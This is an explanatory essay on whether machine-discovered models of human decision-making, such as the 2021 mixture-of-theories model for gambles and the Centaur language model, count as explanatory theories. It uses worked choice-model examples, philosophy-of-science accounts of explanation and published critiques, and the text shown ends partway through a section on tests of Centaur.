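# When a Machine-Discovered Model of Behavior Counts as an Explanatory Theory

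## What is a machine-discovered model of behavior?

A machine-discovered model of behavior is a rule that predicts what people will choose and whose form was found by an automated search. Researchers choose the range of rules to search and the data to use, but they do not write the resulting rule. It can be an equation, a short computer program or a neural network of restricted design. Economists and psychologists have written models of choice by hand for almost 300 years, and in several kinds of task, automated searches now find models that predict better than the handwritten ones.

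The best-known case is a model of how people choose between gambles, which Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues described in 2021 in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*. The model correctly predicts which gamble most people prefer in about 84% of problems not used to fit it. Sudeep Bhatia and Lisheng He, whose summary of the work appears in the NOMIS Foundation's *Machine-generated theories of human decision-making*, wrote that "the task of theory generation can be outsourced to powerful machine-learning algorithms."

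A model found by the search may forecast well because it captures what produces the choices, or because it compresses regularities in one dataset that have some other source. Someone who credits a model only with its forecasts treats it as a *predictor*. A model is an *explanatory theory* if there is evidence that it captures what produces the choices at a stated level of description, such as the steps a person goes through or the features of a gamble that sway a population. Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths, in *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions*, draw the same distinction using prospect theory, which was written by hand. It supplies a formula for which of two lotteries people will favor and also a reason, which is that losses move people more than gains do. The 2021 model would need evidence beyond its 84% to count as an explanatory theory.

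### Predicting one choice

Suppose a person is offered either 50 for sure or a 60% chance of 100, with nothing otherwise. A *choice model* is a function that takes a description of the options and returns the probability that a person picks each one. It returns probabilities because people differ and the same person may choose differently the next time.

The simplest model values each option at its expected payoff, the sum of the payoffs multiplied by their probabilities. The sure option is worth 50 and the gamble 0.6 × 100 = 60. To get from values to probabilities, most models use the *softmax rule*, which makes an option's choice probability proportional to exp(η × its value):

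P(gamble) = exp(60η) / [exp(60η) + exp(50η)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−10η)]

With η = 0.1, this comes to 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. At η = 0, both options are equally likely to be chosen, and as η grows, nearly everyone takes the higher-valued one. η is a *parameter*, a quantity that the model's form does not specify and that researchers set by fitting the model to data. In a *discovered model*, the search has found the form as well as the parameter values.

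Expected utility theory keeps the sum but replaces each payoff x with its worth to the person, u(x), so that an option's value is Σ p·u(x). Researchers usually assume that u flattens as payoffs grow. For example, u(x) = 10√x, chosen here only because it keeps the value of 100 at 100, raises the value of the sure 50 to about 70.7 and leaves the gamble at 60. With the same η, the gamble's share then drops from 73% to about 26%.

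Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 to account for choices that expected utility theory predicts incorrectly. In prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and losses count for more than gains of the same size. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard example of an even chance of winning or losing $100, which most people turn down although its expected payoff is zero, the same as refusing. If losses count double, the bet is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 200 = −50. People also replace each probability p with a decision weight π(p), which typically exceeds p for rare events, so the value becomes Σ π(p)·u(x). If the 60% chance in the earlier gamble has a decision weight of 0.5, and the square-root curve still applies, the gamble is worth 50 against 70.7 for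 the alternative, and its share of choices falls to about 11%.

A model without the curve could instead count money at face value and give the 60% chance a weight of 0.393. The gamble would then be worth 39.3 and the sure option 50, and the gamble's share would again be 26%. A person who values the second 50 less than the first and a person who underrates a 60% chance would therefore produce the same figure here, for unrelated reasons. Testing these two particular models on other gambles could distinguish them, but a good score on this gamble could not show which one is right.

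NYU's *A very quick primer on risky choice and prospect theory* includes two real problems from the dataset behind the 2021 model. In the first, gamble A pays 26 with probability 0.95 and loses 1 otherwise, while gamble B pays 21 with probability 0.95 and 23 otherwise. A has the higher expected payoff (24.65 against 21.10), but the 15 participants chose B 63% of the time. In the second, A pays 8 or occasionally 37, while B loses 31 three times in four and otherwise pays about 87. Participants chose B 22% of the time. The expected-payoff model with η = 0.1 predicts 41% for B in the first problem and 25% in the second, so its squared errors are about 0.046 and 0.001. Their average, about 0.023, is the model's *mean squared error* (MSE) on the pair. A lower MSE is better, but a model can't reach zero because the choice rates come from small samples. The 15 people in the first problem differed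 so much (a standard deviation of 0.38) that sampling alone would produce an expected squared error of about 0.01 between their average and the wider population's.

A flexible enough model can fit its data with almost no error by reproducing such accidents along with the real pattern. This is *overfitting*, and it leads to a poor score on *held-out data*, which researchers don't use to build or select the model. Overfitting is more likely when the dataset is small. Bourgin and colleagues report that in a 2015 prediction contest with 90 choice problems, four standard machine-learning methods given only the raw gambles had test errors between 0.055 and 0.074. BEAST, a hand-written model that adds the results of several kinds of mental sampling to expected value, had a test error of 0.0099.

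### The 2021 search

To address the shortage of data, Bourgin and colleagues collected choices13k, a dataset of 242,879 judgments on 13,006 pairs of gambles, from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. On average, 16 people faced each problem, and each participant earned $0.75 plus a tenth of the winnings from one problem drawn at random. Peterson and colleagues used 9,831 of the problems, more than 30 times as many as in the largest earlier dataset. Seror (2026) explains in *A Random Rule Model* that this subset leaves out problems with hidden probabilities and problems without feedback on outcomes, and also gives reasons to doubt how attentive the participants were.

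Peterson and colleagues searched through nested classes of models. One class contains another when every model in the smaller class is a special case of the larger one. For example, expected payoff is expected utility with u(x) = x. For each class, they built a neural network whose architecture enforces that class's assumptions and learned the rest from data. They fitted it to about 9,000 problems, tested it on about 1,000 others, and averaged the results over 50 such runs. If the larger class predicts held-out choices better, then something the smaller class rules out matters to those choices. This inference assumes that fitting found nearly the best model in each class, which nobody can guarantee for neural networks.

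In the network for expected utility, a small subnetwork receives each payoff and returns its utility. The probabilities serve as the fixed weights that add these utilities up, and a softmax output turns the two totals into a choice probability. The designers never told the network what u should look like. It found a curve with diminishing returns and an asymmetry between gains and losses, much as theorists had proposed, and with a quarter of the data it already predicted better than any of their formulas. Prospect theory needs a second subnetwork for π. (In its later, "cumulative" version, which weights ranked outcomes and treats gains and losses separately, it did better than the original on small amounts of data and slightly worse on large ones.)

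The next class, "value-based," replaces the sum with a single network that takes all the payoffs and probabilities of a gamble and returns a value. This allows violations of the independence axiom, under which mixing two gambles with the same third one should not reverse a preference between them. The "context-dependent" class also drops the assumption that a gamble has a value of its own. A single network takes both gambles and outputs the probability of choosing one over the other, so preferences may be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

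| Class | What the networks learn | Test MSE in Seror's re-run |
|---|---|---|
| Neural expected utility | u, in V = Σ p·u(x) | 0.0222 |
| Neural prospect theory | u and π, in V = Σ π(p)·u(x) | 0.0206 |
| Value-based | V = f(payoffs, probabilities) of one gamble | 0.0192 |
| Context-dependent | P(A) = g(both gambles) | 0.0134 |
| Mixture of theories | two u's, two π's, and when to use each | 0.0114 |

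Peterson and colleagues also counted how often each model assigned a probability above 50% to the option most participants chose. Neural expected utility did so 81.41% of the time, neural prospect theory 82.33%, and the unconstrained context-dependent network 84.81%. These gains look small beside the fall in MSE because the count ignores margins. If 90% of people chose an option, forecasts of 51% and 90% count equally. By both measures, the largest improvement comes when the model allows the value of one gamble to depend on the other.

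The unconstrained network does not show what that dependence consists of, so Peterson and colleagues returned to the prospect-theory sum and let u and π vary with selected information. Accuracy hardly changed when utilities could depend on the other payoffs within the same gamble. It improved markedly when they could depend on the payoffs of both gambles, and letting them also depend on the probabilities added little. The researchers then looked for the problems where the classic theories were least accurate relative to the network. They found two main kinds, pairs in which every outcome of one gamble is better than every outcome of the other and pairs that require a tradeoff between a likely loss and high uncertainty.

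The model they built from these clues, the *mixture of theories*, has two utility functions and two weighting functions. It also has two selector networks, which each take both gambles as input and return a pair of weights that add up to one. One selector's weights blend the utility functions, and the other's blend the weighting functions. When one gamble dominates, the model skips valuation and gives the worse gamble a fixed, learned probability of being chosen. All the parts are trained together. With the made-up functions from the 50-or-100 choice, a selector that put 0.7 on face value and 0.3 on the square-root curve would value the sure 50 at 56.2 and the gamble still at 60, so the model would predict the gamble in about 59% of choices. If the gamble's prize rises, the selector may return different weights, which would change the value of the same sure 50.

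After fitting, one utility function treated gains and losses alike and the other showed loss aversion. One weighting function was a straight line and the other overweighted low probabilities. The largest payoff, the smallest payoff and how much the payoffs varied best predicted which utility function the model applied. The mixture predicted 84.15% of majority choices, close to the unconstrained network, and needed less data to reach that accuracy. Its mean squared error (MSE) was slightly lower than the network's, and the difference was clearer in Seror's re-run. In the same re-run, however, a standard ensemble of decision trees given summary statistics of the gambles was more accurate than the mixture, with an MSE of 0.0096.

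The mixture appeals to theorists because its parts have names and a history. Peterson and colleagues motivated it with the hypothesis that people use different strategies for different problems. But the main data are proportions over about 16 people per problem, and these could also shift from problem to problem if each person stuck to one strategy. When fitted to individual participants, the mixture had an average MSE of 0.058, compared with 0.063 for a standard version of prospect theory. This is evidence that the mixture describes individuals somewhat better, but it doesn't show that anyone switches strategies.

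Hand-written theories did better than the headline result suggests. When data were as limited as in earlier experiments, researchers' own models tended to predict better than the learned ones, and BEAST predicted best. The learned models overtook them only as the data grew. Peterson and colleagues suggest that small datasets may have kept psychological theories simpler than behavior is. They call the mixture found by the search a descriptive theory, and write that it will take human ingenuity to turn it into a process model (an account of the steps by which a person arrives at a choice) or a normative one (an account of why choosing that way would make sense).

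### Other forms, and what depends on their status

Some searches work outside a neural network. In *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk*, Hong, Fan and Wang (2026) used symbolic regression, which searches over combinations of mathematical operations, to find short equations for how people choose which of two uncertain prospects to invest in. Language models can write choice models as programs. In *Generating Computational Cognitive Models using Large Language Models*, Rmus, Jagadish and colleagues (2025) had them propose Python functions, fitted each function to participants' data and fed the scores back for ten rounds. Very small recurrent networks, which carry information from one trial to the next, predicted the decisions of individual people and animals better than traditional theories did, according to Neuroscience News' *Tiny AI Models Reveal How We Really Make Decisions*. Researchers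 also train large language models further on records of psychology experiments until the models predict participants' next choices.

A reader can take in one of Hong and colleagues' equations at a glance, unlike a large language model, but that does not settle whether either is an explanation. Some researchers who run these searches are careful about calling their results explanations. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) offers its programs as "mechanistic hypotheses" and explicitly declines to claim that they are the true account of how the players decide. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) goes further and calls predictive accuracy insufficient for the aims of cognitive modeling.

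The risk for science is that researchers build on a mechanism that does not exist. In *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) ran an automated search for models of risky choice, first using only participants' choices and then adding transcripts of them thinking aloud. For 69.4% of participants, the second search found a model with a different kind of structure, and the models from that search predicted held-out choices better. Researchers who inferred the mechanism from the first search would therefore have described a different one for most participants.

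The same uncertainty matters in *value learning*, in which a machine infers a person's preferences from behavior so that it can act on them. Bourgin and colleagues suggest that good models of choice could help build artificial agents that are better aligned with people's preferences. Inferring preferences from choices requires an assumption about how preferences give rise to choices. Suppose someone repeatedly takes the sure 50. If money matters less to her the more of it she has, the sure 50 is what she wants, and the machine should take it on her behalf. If she values money at face value but underrates a 60% chance, the gamble would serve her own preferences better. Both models predicted a 26% chance that she would gamble, so a machine that had only this forecast could not determine which option to pick for her.

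## What does an explanation need beyond correct predictions?

Philosophers of science disagree about what an explanation needs beyond a correct prediction. Kitcher's *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* dates the modern study of explanation to 1948, when Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim published *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*. Their account gives explanation and prediction the same logical form, so it requires very little beyond a correct prediction. Later philosophers added conditions. The mixture of theories, which blends two utility functions and two weighting functions to suit each pair of gambles, meets some of these conditions and fails others, so whether it explains anything depends partly on which account is right.

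### Laws and patterns

Hempel and Oppenheim begin with a thermometer plunged into hot water, in which the mercury briefly drops before it rises. The glass warms and expands first, leaving more room for the mercury, which then warms and expands more than the glass did. On their account, an explanation of this kind combines facts about the case with general laws. Together, the facts and laws must entail the event, the derivation must need the laws, and the claims must be testable and true. A prediction must meet the same conditions and differs only in that someone gives the derivation before the event instead of after it.

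The mixture comes close to qualifying. The payoffs and probabilities of two gambles are the facts, the fitted functions serve as the laws, and the share of people who will take each gamble follows by arithmetic. In the earlier example, which used invented functions, the mixture predicted that 59% of people would choose a 60% chance of 100 over a sure 50. But Hempel and Oppenheim considered only laws without exceptions in their article, and the mixture gives only probabilities. Hempel later allowed statistical laws to explain a single event if they made it highly probable, and 59% is not high. On his later account, the mixture could explain why about 59% of a large group gambled, but not why one particular person did.

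The fitted functions may also not be laws. A generalization can be true by accident, as when every coin in someone's pocket happens to be silver. Wesley Salmon, in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation* (1989), counts what makes a statement a law among the most vexing problems for this account. A function fitted to online workers' choices between small gambles might also hold only by accident.

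To remedy such difficulties, Kitcher proposed in *Explanatory Unification* (1981) that scientists explain more when they can derive more conclusions from fewer patterns of argument. A pattern is an argument with blanks and instructions for filling them in. The philosopher Jeffrey Roland's example is an argument from common descent, which has four premises, a blank for a trait and blanks for groups of organisms. Patterns should also be stringent, meaning that only arguments of a particular form count as instances. Without a condition like this, a table of 13,006 choice rates would be a perfect unifier, because the single instruction "find the problem and read off the rate" yields every result.

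The fitted mixture unifies nearly 10,000 problems under one pattern, and if its selectors never varied, it would reduce to prospect theory (apart from its rule for dominated gambles). The pattern's stringency is harder to judge. Before fitting, the selector networks could have taken so many forms that the same pattern could have yielded very different choice rates, but after fitting it allows exactly one choice rate per problem. The same is true of the unconstrained network that Peterson and colleagues trained on both gambles with no theory built in, so unification alone gives little reason to prefer the mixture.

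Both accounts also have trouble with the direction of explanation. The formula for a pendulum lets anyone calculate its period from its length or its length from its period, but the length explains the period and not the other way around. Barnes (1992) argues that unification cannot account for this asymmetry and that Kitcher's account therefore has a problem much like Hempel's. Someone who knows the 59% and every other quantity in the mixture can likewise calculate the prize, although people's choices did not determine the prize.

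### Interventions and mechanisms

Woodward (1997) argues that an explanation shows how the outcome would have differed if something else had been different. For example, a pendulum's length helps explain its period, but not the reverse, because shortening the pendulum changes its period, while changing the period by taking the pendulum to the Moon leaves its length the same. The relation an explanation describes must in principle support interventions, and it must be invariant, meaning that it stays the same as other things change. Hitchcock and Woodward add that an intervention on a variable may affect the outcome only through that variable. An experimenter who doubles a prize and also prints it in red has not intervened cleanly on the size of the prize, because the color could also affect the outcome.

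What-if questions can separate models that make the same forecast. In the earlier example, a square-root curve for money and a decision weight of 0.393 for a 60% chance both predicted that people would choose the gamble 26% of the time. If the prize had been 200 instead of 100, the curve would make the gamble worth 0.6 × 141.4 = 84.9, against 70.7 for the sure 50, and about 80% of people would take it. The decision weight would make it worth 78.6, against 50, and about 95% would take it, so at most one of these predictions is right.

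On Woodward's account, the mixture explains quite a lot. The researchers chose the payoffs and probabilities, so the model's predictions about changed payoffs rest on actual manipulations. The unconstrained network has the same support, but neither model has comparable support for claims about its own parts. Finding out what a person would have chosen with the mixture's other utility function would require changing how she values money without changing the gambles, and the data include no such manipulation. Invariance also comes in degrees. According to the review *Comments on Woodward, "Making Things Happen"*, Woodward's later book makes the explanatory value of a set of equations depend on how stable the relations are.

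In *When mechanistic models explain*, Craver agrees that explanations answer what-if questions but thinks they do so by describing a mechanism. A barometer reliably predicts sunny weather but does not explain it. Craver calls a model "phenomenal" if it only reproduces the relation between inputs and outputs. A "how-possibly" model describes parts and activities that could produce the behavior, and a "how-actually" model describes those that do.

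Craver's main example is the set of equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 for the electrical pulse of a nerve cell. The term for the sodium current contains m³h, in which m and h vary with voltage and time. Hodgkin and Huxley pictured sodium flowing when three particles are all in place, each with probability m, and nothing blocks the way, with probability h. But they insisted that the success of the equations was no evidence for this picture, since equations of a very different form would probably have predicted equally well. They had used two variables for sodium because the curves were easier to fit with two than with one. In Craver's view, biologists could explain the pulse only once they had found the protein channels in the cell membrane and learned how these open and close.

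The mixture's two utility functions have much the same problem as m³h: their fit alone does not show that people switch between two ways of valuing money. Kaplan and Craver, in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, hold that a mathematical model explains only if its elements plausibly map onto elements of the mechanism. Something in the person would therefore have to correspond to each utility function and to the selector that blends them. Without evidence of that, the mixture is at most a how-possibly model. The unconstrained network explains as much about payoffs as the mixture on Woodward's account, but on Craver's it is merely a phenomenal model because it proposes no parts of a mechanism.

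Studying the model more closely would not show whether its parts correspond to anything in the person. *Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation* (2020) gives the example of computer simulations of vision, which may reproduce what people see without anyone supposing that the visual system contains the simulation's symbols and operations. A short program with a clearly labeled step for loss aversion could likewise correspond to nothing in the person.

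Craver defends the demand for mechanisms on practical grounds. He cites experiments in which the psychologist Daniel Povinelli gave chimpanzees a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube that had a trap in its floor. Three of the seven chimpanzees learned to insert the stick at the end farther from the peanut. When Povinelli turned the tube over so that the trap no longer did anything, they carried on as before, since they had learned a rule that worked but did not understand the trap.

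*Minimal models and canonical neural computations* (2014) argues that work in computational neuroscience creates difficulties for the mapping condition, and Ross, in *Dynamical Models and Explanation*, disputes the stronger claim that all explanations in neuroscience are mechanistic. Many psychologists instead follow the vision scientist David Marr, who held that a system needs to be described at three levels. The computational level covers what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. For a cash register, this is addition and the reasons it suits a shop. The algorithmic level covers the representations and steps, such as digits and carrying, and the implementation level covers the physical parts, such as gears or chips.

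Marr's scheme is more lenient than Kaplan and Craver's condition because it allows a model to explain at one level without describing the others. But the mixture does not give a complete explanation at any level. It specifies which choices go with which gambles but, as Peterson and colleagues acknowledged, it does not explain why choosing that way would serve anyone well or describe the steps a person goes through.

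### The case for prediction alone

These conditions would matter little if prediction were the proper aim. The economist Milton Friedman argued in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953) that economists should judge a theory by how well it predicts the phenomena it is meant to cover, not by whether its assumptions are realistic. An expert billiard player makes his shots as if he could calculate the angles by formula, so a theory that assumes he does will predict his shots well even though he doesn't. Friedman and Leonard Savage had already used this example in 1948 to defend expected utility theory. By the same reasoning, the objection that nobody has two utility functions in her head does not count against the mixture.

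Friedman thought some accurate theories were better than others. For example, we can predict where a tree's leaves will be by treating each leaf as if it deliberately sought the most sunlight. The theory that sunlight makes leaves grow predicts the same positions, but Friedman found it more attractive because it is part of a more general theory that has survived tests in a wider range of cases. An economist could therefore prefer one of two equally accurate choice models without asking which was realistic.

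In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman criticized the usual alternative, which is to assume that a particular kind of process produced the data and then estimate its parameters. Most statisticians work this way, he wrote, while a small minority treat the process as unknown and look for any algorithm that predicts well. If the assumed process is wrong, the estimated parameters describe the model and not nature. Breiman argued that a more accurate model gives more reliable information about the process, even if that information takes extra work to extract. His argument clearly counts against prospect theory, whose parameters psychologists have estimated for decades and which now predicts less well than the networks do.

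Tal Yarkoni and Jacob Westfall made this case for psychology in 2017. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Making the Case for Prediction Over Explanation*, they regard the field's failed replications as failed predictions. Psychologists had fitted their models to data from one experiment, reported a significant result, and never checked whether the model could predict the results of another. Yarkoni and Westfall recommended machine learning as the remedy, and expected it to produce less elegant models. If behavior has many small causes, as seems likely, elegant models may always have been a mistake.

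### How tuning for prediction distorts a model

Yarkoni and Westfall also wrote that a "biased, psychologically implausible model" can often predict better than one closer to the real mechanism. *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy* (Del Giudice, 2024) discusses what this means for people who read a predictive model as an explanation. Apart from random noise, a model's expected squared error is the sum of its squared bias and its variance. Bias is the error that remains on average over many samples, and variance comes from fitting chance patterns in one sample. A simpler model usually has more bias and less variance, so a false simplification can improve a model's predictions.

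Suppose that losses count 1.3 times as much as gains, and that a small experiment estimates the extra 0.3 without bias but with a standard error of 0.4. The expected squared error of that estimate is 0.4² = 0.16. A model that ignores loss aversion has a squared error of only 0.3² = 0.09. Shrinking the estimate to 36% of its size reduces the expected squared error further, to (0.64 × 0.3)² + (0.36 × 0.4)² ≈ 0.058. The shrunken estimate is therefore the best of the three for forecasting choices, but it is a poor guide to how much losses matter, because it averages 0.11 when the true value is 0.3.

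Machine-learning methods routinely use regularization, which shrinks estimates, and some set many effects to exactly zero. Del Giudice warns that a short list of nonzero effects from such a method is weak evidence that only a few things matter, because the method tends to return a short list in any case.

Equally accurate models can also suggest conflicting explanations, which Breiman called the Rashomon effect. Sanchis-Segura and colleagues trained five classifiers to tell men from women by the volumes of their brain regions. All five were right 86–90% of the time, and their scores for individuals had an average correlation of 0.87, but the regions that mattered most varied substantially between classifiers. The researchers took this as evidence against distinct male and female brain types. Del Giudice considers this inference a version of the same fallacy, because he expects predictive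 models to disagree in this way even about a stable phenomenon.

The mixture is less exposed to these distortions than the brain classifiers. Del Giudice notes that regularization matters less in large datasets. With a hundred times as much data, the standard error in the loss example would fall to 0.04, and the extra weight in the best predictor would be 0.29. Payoffs are also free of measurement error, which elsewhere can make a well-measured variable look more important than one with more influence. But a large dataset does not remove the Rashomon effect. The ensemble of decision trees in Seror's re-run predicted better than the mixture and contains no utility functions.

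Friedman could accept all of this, since he never treated a theory's assumptions as descriptions. His position is harder to defend when someone wants to change behavior. The billiard formula predicts an expert's shots, but a coach who wants to improve a beginner's game, or to know how the expert will play when tired, needs to know something about what players actually do.

Jake Hofman and colleagues proposed in *Nature* in 2021 that social scientists should pursue explanation and prediction together. They classified research by whether it focuses on particular effects or on predicting outcomes, and by whether it deals with existing conditions or with changed ones, such as those after an intervention. Explanatory studies typically estimate the effect of a change without measuring how well it predicts the overall outcome, while predictive studies typically forecast outcomes only under the conditions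 that produced the data. They wanted more "integrative" work, which predicts outcomes under changed conditions. The mixture's score on held-out gambles is a predictive result, because those gambles came from the same pool as the rest. A forecast of how choice rates would shift if the gambles were displayed in a new way would be integrative.

### Wang's conditions for claiming an explanation

In the position paper *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (2026) proposes a standard that researchers can apply without first choosing among the philosophical accounts. The paper is about large language models, which can both predict a choice and produce a plausible reason for it. Wang separates three claims that researchers tend to conflate.

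| Claim | Evidence that supports it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Decision prediction | Accurate forecasts of choices outside the fitted data | Why people made those choices |
| Rationale generation | Judgments that the stated reasons are plausible and fit known theory | Whether those reasons produced the choice |
| Decision explanation | Tests that tie the account to a stated target and separate it from weaker rivals | Anything beyond the target, task and population tested |

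A system that forecasts choices from correlations and then adds a persuasive story would deserve credit for its predictions and its rationales, but it would not have explained the choices. Wang allows intermediate credit for proposing a mechanism worth testing. The reasons people give for their own choices need the same caution. In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues, participants gave convincing reasons for choices they had not made, after researchers secretly switched the outcomes.

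Wang considers the strongest opposing view to be that an accurate prediction with a psychologically plausible reason is already an explanation. Wang replies that counting such a prediction as an explanation is exactly what requires evidence, which mostly restates the disagreement. The two models that both predicted 26% are a better reply, because each has a plausible psychological reason, yet they give different predictions of what people would do if the prize were 200.

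Wang says that anyone who claims an explanation must name its target, rule out weaker rivals, validate it in a way that suits the target, and limit its scope. The target could be a preference, a decision strategy, the information people use, the steps of a mental process, the influence of context, or the makeup of a population. Equations need a stated target at least as much as language models do, because their symbols don't show what they refer to. For example, the mixture's functions could stand for strategies that each person switches between, or for types of people who never switch. The forecast of 59% for the gamble came from blending two utility functions. But if 71% of people always took money at face value and the other 29% always followed the square-root curve, the share choosing the gamble would be 0.71 × 73% + 0.29 × 26%, which is also about 59%.

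Equations have different rivals to rule out. Most of the rivals that Wang lists produce verbal explanations, such as a model that writes a reason after it has seen the choice, or one that repeats textbook vocabulary. An equation from symbolic regression contains no verbal explanation, so its serious rival is another equation with a different structure and similar accuracy. A researcher can still add an after-the-fact explanation by looking at a fitted curve and calling it loss aversion. Wang's list applies almost unchanged to programs written by language models. A model trained on the psychology literature can name a variable after a known bias whether or not the bias influenced the choices. Deleting the comments and renaming the variables would leave every prediction the same, so accurate predictions are not evidence that the names are right.

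Wang recommends validating a claim with evidence that would vary with the process it describes. Researchers who claim to have found loss sensitivity could move the reference point, and those who make a claim about attention could track eye movements. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (Carvalho and Lampinen, 2025) describes a case in which response times counted against a model that people's routes alone would have favored. In that model, people plan each route afresh, which explained how they reached new goals close to a familiar route but implied slow responses. In a second model, people store predictions about where their actions lead. This correctly implied fast responses but could not explain how people reached the new goals. To account for both findings, the researchers proposed that people rehearse possible detours in advance and store the results.

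When researchers use a language model, they must check whether its written reasoning reflects how it arrived at its forecast, and Wang cites evidence that it often does not. Equations and short programs don't need this check because they state the whole computation that produces the prediction. Whether that computation resembles anything in the person is a separate question, and equations and short programs have no advantage over language models there.

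The limit on scope applies equally to equations. If an equation was fitted to choices between small gambles made by online workers, none of its terms record who made the choices or that the gambles were small, so someone who reads it in a textbook may think it describes people in general.

Wang sets no numerical threshold because a measure suited to one target may be irrelevant to another. The standard still gives a fairly definite result for the mixture, which gets credit for prediction and for a hypothesis about switching strategies. To claim more, researchers would have to follow the same people through many problems and show that each person's way of valuing money changes with the gambles as the selectors predict.

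## Does predicting many experiments at once make a model a theory?

The mixture of theories covers only choices between two gambles, so its accuracy might depend on quirks of that one task. Coincidence is less plausible when a model also predicts how people recall digits, learn categories and play slot machines. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Allen Newell called for unified theories of cognition with this breadth. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presented a language model called Centaur as a step toward such a theory.

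### What Centaur is and what it predicts

Binz and colleagues started with Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. Language models predict the next piece of a text, so the researchers transcribed 160 psychological experiments by hand into a dataset called Psych-101, which contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants. Each transcript covers one person's whole session, including the instructions and, for each trial, what the person saw, how they responded and what happened next.

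They then fine-tuned Llama, training it further on the new text. They left its original parameters unchanged and added trainable ones equal to 0.15% of the original total. Only errors in predicting people's responses counted in training, so Centaur learned to predict what participants do, not how experimenters word their instructions.

The measure of success is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the person's response. Lower is better, and guessing between two options scores ln 2, or about 0.69.

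| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model | Guessing (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 | varies |
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Third option added | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 1.10 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none | 2.0 |

For the top row, Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. Its score of 0.44 means that it typically assigned a probability of 64% to the response a person made. The cognitive models, which researchers had built for particular tasks, typically assigned 57%. Centaur beat these models in all but one experiment.

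The other rows come from experiments outside Psych-101. The new cover story, about magic carpets, was used for a game that Psych-101 includes only with other stories, such as one about spaceships. The third option came from Maggie's farm, an extended version of a two-option slot-machine game. Psych-101 has no three-option games but has some with more than three, so the change was milder for Centaur than for the cognitive model, whose parameters came from the two-option game. The logic questions came from the Law School Admission Test, and Binz and colleagues deliberately kept logical reasoning out of the training data.

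*Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), a preprint of the same work, expressed the scores as a share of the distance from guessing to perfect prediction. The model covered 62% of that distance on Maggie's farm, 26% with the magic carpets and only 18% on the logic questions. It clearly learned something that carries over to a new domain, but it failed to predict most of what people did there.

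The comparison with cognitive models also gives Centaur an advantage. Each cognitive model had a single set of parameters for everyone, while Centaur's input included everything the new participant had done so far. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that researchers normally fit such models to each person. On choices13k, the large set of gambles used to develop the mixture of theories, the preprint reports 0.43 for Centaur and 0.66 for the cognitive model, and 0.66 is barely better than guessing. Some of that gap may come from what Centaur picks up about each person during a session rather than from a better account of how people treat risk.

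### The claims in 2024 and 2025

The preprint called Centaur "the first real candidate for a unified model of human cognition" and predicted a "disruptive impact" on the field. It also judged that Centaur met nine of twelve criteria that Newell had proposed for a theory of cognition. Under "operate in real time," for example, it noted that Centaur took about 30 minutes to simulate one session of a standard task, while a person needs about 20.

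The version in *Nature* dropped the phrase "first real candidate" and the forecast of disruption, and it moved Newell's criteria to a supplement. It concluded more modestly that researchers can discover models that capture behavior across many domains, and that these models could guide the development of theories. In both versions, Binz and colleagues left it to future research to translate Centaur into a unified theory, so they did not claim that it already was one. But they did state in both that Centaur can "predict and simulate" human behavior in any experiment that can be expressed in natural language, and most of the critics' experiments test that claim.

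### Behavior without cognition

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, acknowledge that Binz and colleagues tempered their claim, but argue that Centaur leads away from a theory of cognition. In their view, such a theory must specify mechanisms, and Centaur specifies none, so it is on the way to "a unified model of behavior *sans* cognition." They contrast it with Soar and ACT-R, two long-established cognitive architectures (computer models that researchers apply to many tasks). No serious theory of this kind allows memories of events to become more available as time passes, or people to remember long lists of words better than short ones. Centaur could reproduce either pattern if its training data contained it.

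For the same reason, Orr and colleagues think psychologists would have learned nothing if Centaur had predicted poorly, and so they conclude that the model "isn't even wrong." The fault could have been in the data, the fine-tuning, the network's architecture or any of 70 billion parameters, and none of these is a claim about the mind.

This objection fails to distinguish Centaur before training from Centaur after training. An untrained network of its size can fit almost any regularity, but the trained one gives a definite probability for every response and can be badly mistaken. Part of the objection survives, because such a mistake does not count against any stated hypothesis about how people think. By contrast, if ACT-R predicts forgetting at the wrong rate, that is evidence against its account of memory. This part of the objection would hold even if Centaur passed every behavioral test,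 so it will not persuade anyone who, like Friedman, judges theories by their predictions alone.

Binz and colleagues looked for a link to the brain and found that Centaur's internal states predicted brain activity during one of the tasks better than Llama's did, although neither model had been trained on brain data. Orr and colleagues reply that the analysis fitted a separate regression for every participant and brain region. The analysis therefore shows that Centaur's states contain task-relevant information, which any good predictor of behavior would need, but it doesn't match any part of Centaur to a part of the brain.

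### Tests of Centaur's behavior

In *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), Bowers, Puebla and colleagues changed simple features of experiments, gave Centaur absurd instructions, and found what they call wildly implausible behavior. Cathleen O'Grady reported in *Science* (*Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, 2025) that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, while people commonly manage about seven. The critics could also prompt it to respond within one millisecond.

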